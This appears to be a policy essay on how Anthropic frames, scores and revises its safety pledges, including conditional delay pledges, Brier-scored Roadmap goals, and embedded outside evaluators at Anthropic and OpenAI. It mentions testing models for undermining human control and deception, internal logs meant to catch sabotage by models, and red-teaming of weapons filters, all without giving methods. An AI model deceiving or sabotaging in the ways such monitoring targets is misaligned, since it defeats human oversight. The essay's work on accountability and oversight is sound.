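Some safety measures are worth taking only if every leading developer takes them. An honest pledge to take them is therefore conditional, such as "we will do this if the others do." Anthropic has two pledges to delay a model that work roughly like this. One applies when it has a clear lead, and the other when it is the only developer that hasn't contained the risk. A third, weaker pledge covers ordinary times. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's protection is significantly better, and could adopt it for about the same cost or less, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

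A conditional pledge is worth little unless competitors know how to satisfy the condition. Anthropic requires "strong evidence" about all the relevant competitors but doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. Suppose there are three competitors, each with a 70% chance of having contained the risk. If these chances are independent, there is a 34% chance that all three have contained it. But if one that has contained the risk has only a 50% chance of being able to prove it to Anthropic, the chance that the condition is met falls to 4% (0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35). A pledge to match careful competitors would then almost never apply, even though competitors were often careful. The pledge would be more useful if Anthropic named a kind of proof it would accept, such as a report from an evaluator working inside each company.

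The condition also determines what happens when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors lacked similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if others do, or if it has a clear lead, so uncertainty about competitors has become a reason to leave safeguards weak instead of a reason to keep them strong. The old policy was better for safety only if Anthropic would have honoured it, which Williams and Freund already doubted. They prefer a company that is honest about its limits to one that makes commitments it won't keep.

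Mowshowitz thinks these pledges leave out the most likely situation, a close race with a competitor whose safeguards are weaker. If Anthropic won't promise what it would do then, it could publish a forecast instead, such as "we think there is an 85% chance that we would carry on." Employees and officials could plan around that figure even if they didn't like it.

### Scoring the Roadmap

Anthropic describes its Roadmap goals as "ambitious but achievable" and has attached a level of confidence to many of them. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of goals it has completed or changed, preserves the original wording. Four of them show how a company's forecasts can turn out:

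| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report on how data-retention rules affect safety | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished on 29 March |
| Find weaknesses in its own safeguards as well as outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Retired on 19 October, with parts unfinished |
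| Plan and prototype a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | None | Partly done |

The second goal is the best written, because Anthropic chose a test in advance. The company pays outsiders for ways to get past the filters that stop its models from helping with weapons, and the goal was to build an internal method that could match everything those outsiders found. Anthropic later compared an automated system with the outsiders' best attempts on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the outsiders had weeks or months.

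The third goal combined several tasks. Anthropic kept Claude's Constitution up to date. This public document describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. Anthropic also used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in all its recent assessments. It started checking samples of its training data against the Constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because its existing reviews already caught everything the new check found. It tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended.

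For the first three goals, one can calculate an average Brier score. Anthropic gave no numbers, so suppose that "high" means 0.9 and "moderate" means 0.6, and use 0.6 for the whole Constitution goal. Let r be 1 if that goal counts as met and 0 if it doesn't:

score = [(0.9 − 1)² + (0.6 − 1)² + (0.6 − r)²] ÷ 3

The score is 0.11 if the retired goal counts as met and 0.18 if it doesn't (lower is better). Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave these three figures would score 0.19 on average, so even 0.18 is no sign of overconfidence. But three goals are far too few to show that Anthropic is well calibrated, and a stricter grader would raise the score by about 60%.

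The result also depends on what "moderate" means. If it means 0.7, the score is 0.06 or 0.20, depending on the grade. If it means 0.5, the score is 0.17 either way. Readers wouldn't have to guess if the company published numbers. Each number should be the chance of success once the goal is public, since publishing a goal is supposed to make success more likely.

A goal with several parts needs a forecast for each. Anthropic had high confidence in the parts of the Constitution goal that didn't involve interpretability, and these seem to include the testing that fell short. Missing a goal forecast at 0.9 carries a penalty of 0.81, more than the three penalties in the harsher calculation combined. A goal with a deadline also needs a record of the day it was met. Anthropic was highly confident that it would choose and start some long-term security projects by 1 April 2026. It recorded this goal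 as complete on 2 April but didn't say which day it had met it. Counting the Constitution goal as met and adding the security goal to the other three gives an average penalty of about 0.09 if Anthropic met the security goal on time, or 0.29 if it was a day late.

A company could get an excellent score by choosing goals it is almost certain to meet. One of Anthropic's current goals is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for how governments might control the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. Anthropic could safely claim 99% confidence in meeting that goal. The score measures calibration, not ambition, and readers need to look at both. Defenders of ambitious pledges also have a reason to want published odds, because a company that gives a difficult goal a 30% chance can miss it without having misled anyone.

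### Who checks

Anthropic graded all these goals itself. Williams and Freund object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to withhold from the public. Under the RSP, a third party must review the company roughly once a year, but only to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time without considering whether its conclusions were sound.

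Even a review of procedures can be useful. When Anthropic reviewed itself in 2024, it found that some tests were late. It also found that, in one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin its policy called for, and had relied on rough predictions instead. An outsider could have found the second problem by comparing the tests with the policy.

Anthropic must also get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic's own leaders and governing bodies decide whether those conditions hold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers need the Trust's approval and cannot have a financial interest in the company.

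In September 2026, Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He said their role would include verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun work on these terms (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

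The journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators with this access could discover that a company was about to break a pledge. When OpenAI's safety team didn't get the computing power it was promised, outsiders learned about it only after people resigned.

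METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can still withhold. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, a broader power than it described for the embedded team. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

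Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

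Without the evidence Anthropic removed, outsiders can't judge how close the company is to a threshold that bears on its own pledges. Under the RSP, a model counts as highly capable if, among other things, AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is automating research. That classification can trigger an outside review and the pledges to delay. According to White, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR also estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration. Its finding covers a narrower set of tasks than the RSP does, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has reached the threshold.

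Gyges argued before the terms were public that METR could not be a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. The last objection is the most serious for anyone who wants pledges to bind, because the company could remove its checker when it most wanted to break its word. There is also no settled way to fund independent evaluators, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges, although Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

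OpenAI's version is more limited. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, mainly to test whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

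Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

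Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He thinks it may well satisfy the White House accord, which is the promise OpenAI cited. A company that has made two promises on the same subject can choose to be judged by the weaker one, so when it makes a new pledge, it should say whether that pledge replaces an older one.

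Evaluators could start by grading public goals. At each deadline, METR might record whether Anthropic had met, partly met or missed a Roadmap goal. Such a verdict would reveal few commercial secrets and be easier to reach than a judgement about catastrophic risk. The company would no longer be grading itself, though readers would still have to trust METR about evidence they couldn't see.

### Changing a pledge

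METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 AI companies as of December 2025. Eight set conditions for halting development of a model, and all 12 provided for changes to the policy. Companies would be unwise to promise never to change their policies in a field that moves this fast, so they need rules for changing them.

Anthropic must publish any new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and list what changed. It doesn't have to give advance notice, and version 3.0 took effect the day Anthropic announced it.

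A better rule would require, say, 90 days' notice before a company weakens a pledge and none before it strengthens one. In early 2026, Mowshowitz estimated that new models were coming out about two months apart, so 90 days would usually stop a company from relaxing a rule just to release its next model. Employees and officials would also have time to change their plans. To protect them further, the company could keep the old rule for any model it had already started training.

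Karnofsky's objection to rigid commitments applies here too, since a company might have to spend three months on a measure it knew was useless. It could allow itself a faster change if an outside evaluator agreed in writing that the measure had stopped helping.

A change to a pledge is easier to judge when the developer publishes its reasons. On 5 May 2026, ten days before the first deadline for its secure research environment, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September. It explained that it had shifted resources to a broader security programme and doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible within a year or two. But in October it reported that it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolated environments in the near future. It had done little on physical security, which was part of the original idea. Because Anthropic had published its reasons in May, outsiders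 could see that it had been too pessimistic about one part of the project.

Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious because it "simply can't execute" them. Defenders of ambitious pledges should support this rule, because a public goal puts little pressure on staff if managers can lower it whenever they fall behind. But the rule is hard to enforce, because a company running late can nearly always say, often truthfully, that it has moved people to more important work. When Anthropic doubled its testing interval in 2024, after finishing one round late, it argued that rushing made the tests worse. That may be true, but a company that only wanted more time could have given the same reason.

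Requiring the company to grade a goal before changing it would be simpler. Anthropic would then have recorded the secure research environment as a miss in May and set a new goal for September. It would also have graded the Constitution goal, which it retired 18 days after the target date. The company could still explain why it had been right to stop, since a missed forecast doesn't necessarily mean a bad decision.

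The archive already keeps goals from disappearing, as 320 of the climate targets did. However, Anthropic lists its former goals there as completed, fulfilled or retired, and none as missed. The RSP requires Anthropic's Risk Reports to discuss any goals it failed to meet, and it could include this information in the archive too. It should also update its other documents whenever it changes a goal. After retiring the Constitution goal, it left "other measures for upholding Claude's Constitution" on a list of things it expects to have done by the time AI can automate research, which it thinks could be early 2027.

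### A pledge rewritten

One of Anthropic's current goals, due on 1 January 2027, is "moving toward an 'eyes on everything' state" inside the company. It wants central records of all its critical AI development work, and it wants AI to search them for theft, sabotage and worrying behaviour by people or models. Almost any progress would count as moving toward that. With invented figures, a company could replace it with these statements:

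| Part | Wording | How outsiders could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Aspiration | We want a searchable record of every critical step in building our models, so that no person or AI can tamper with one unnoticed. | See whether the company gives the work money and staff |
| Forecast | Now that we have published this goal, we think there is a 60% chance that our central log will cover at least 95% of training runs by 1 January 2027. | An embedded evaluator counts the runs and adds the result to a public score |
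| Commitment | From 1 April 2027, we will not start any training run that costs more than $10 million unless the log covers it. If we do, we will stop the run and publish an account within 14 days. | The evaluator compares the start of each run with the log |
| Revision | We will give 90 days' notice before weakening this commitment, and no change will apply to a run already under way. | Compare the dated versions |

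If the log isn't ready by January, the company may have made a poor forecast, but it hasn't broken a promise. If the log still isn't ready in April, the company can keep its promise by delaying large training runs. The commitment covers much less than "everything," and safety staff may find it less inspiring than the original. But they can still quote the aspiration when they ask for money, and they can tell managers which runs will have to wait if they don't get the money.

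The managers should also estimate how likely they are to keep the commitment. If they think there is a one-in-five chance they would drop the rule to keep up with a competitor, they should publish that figure or accept a penalty for dropping the rule that is large enough to lower the chance. If they wouldn't delay a training run at all for the log, they should publish only the aspiration and the forecast.
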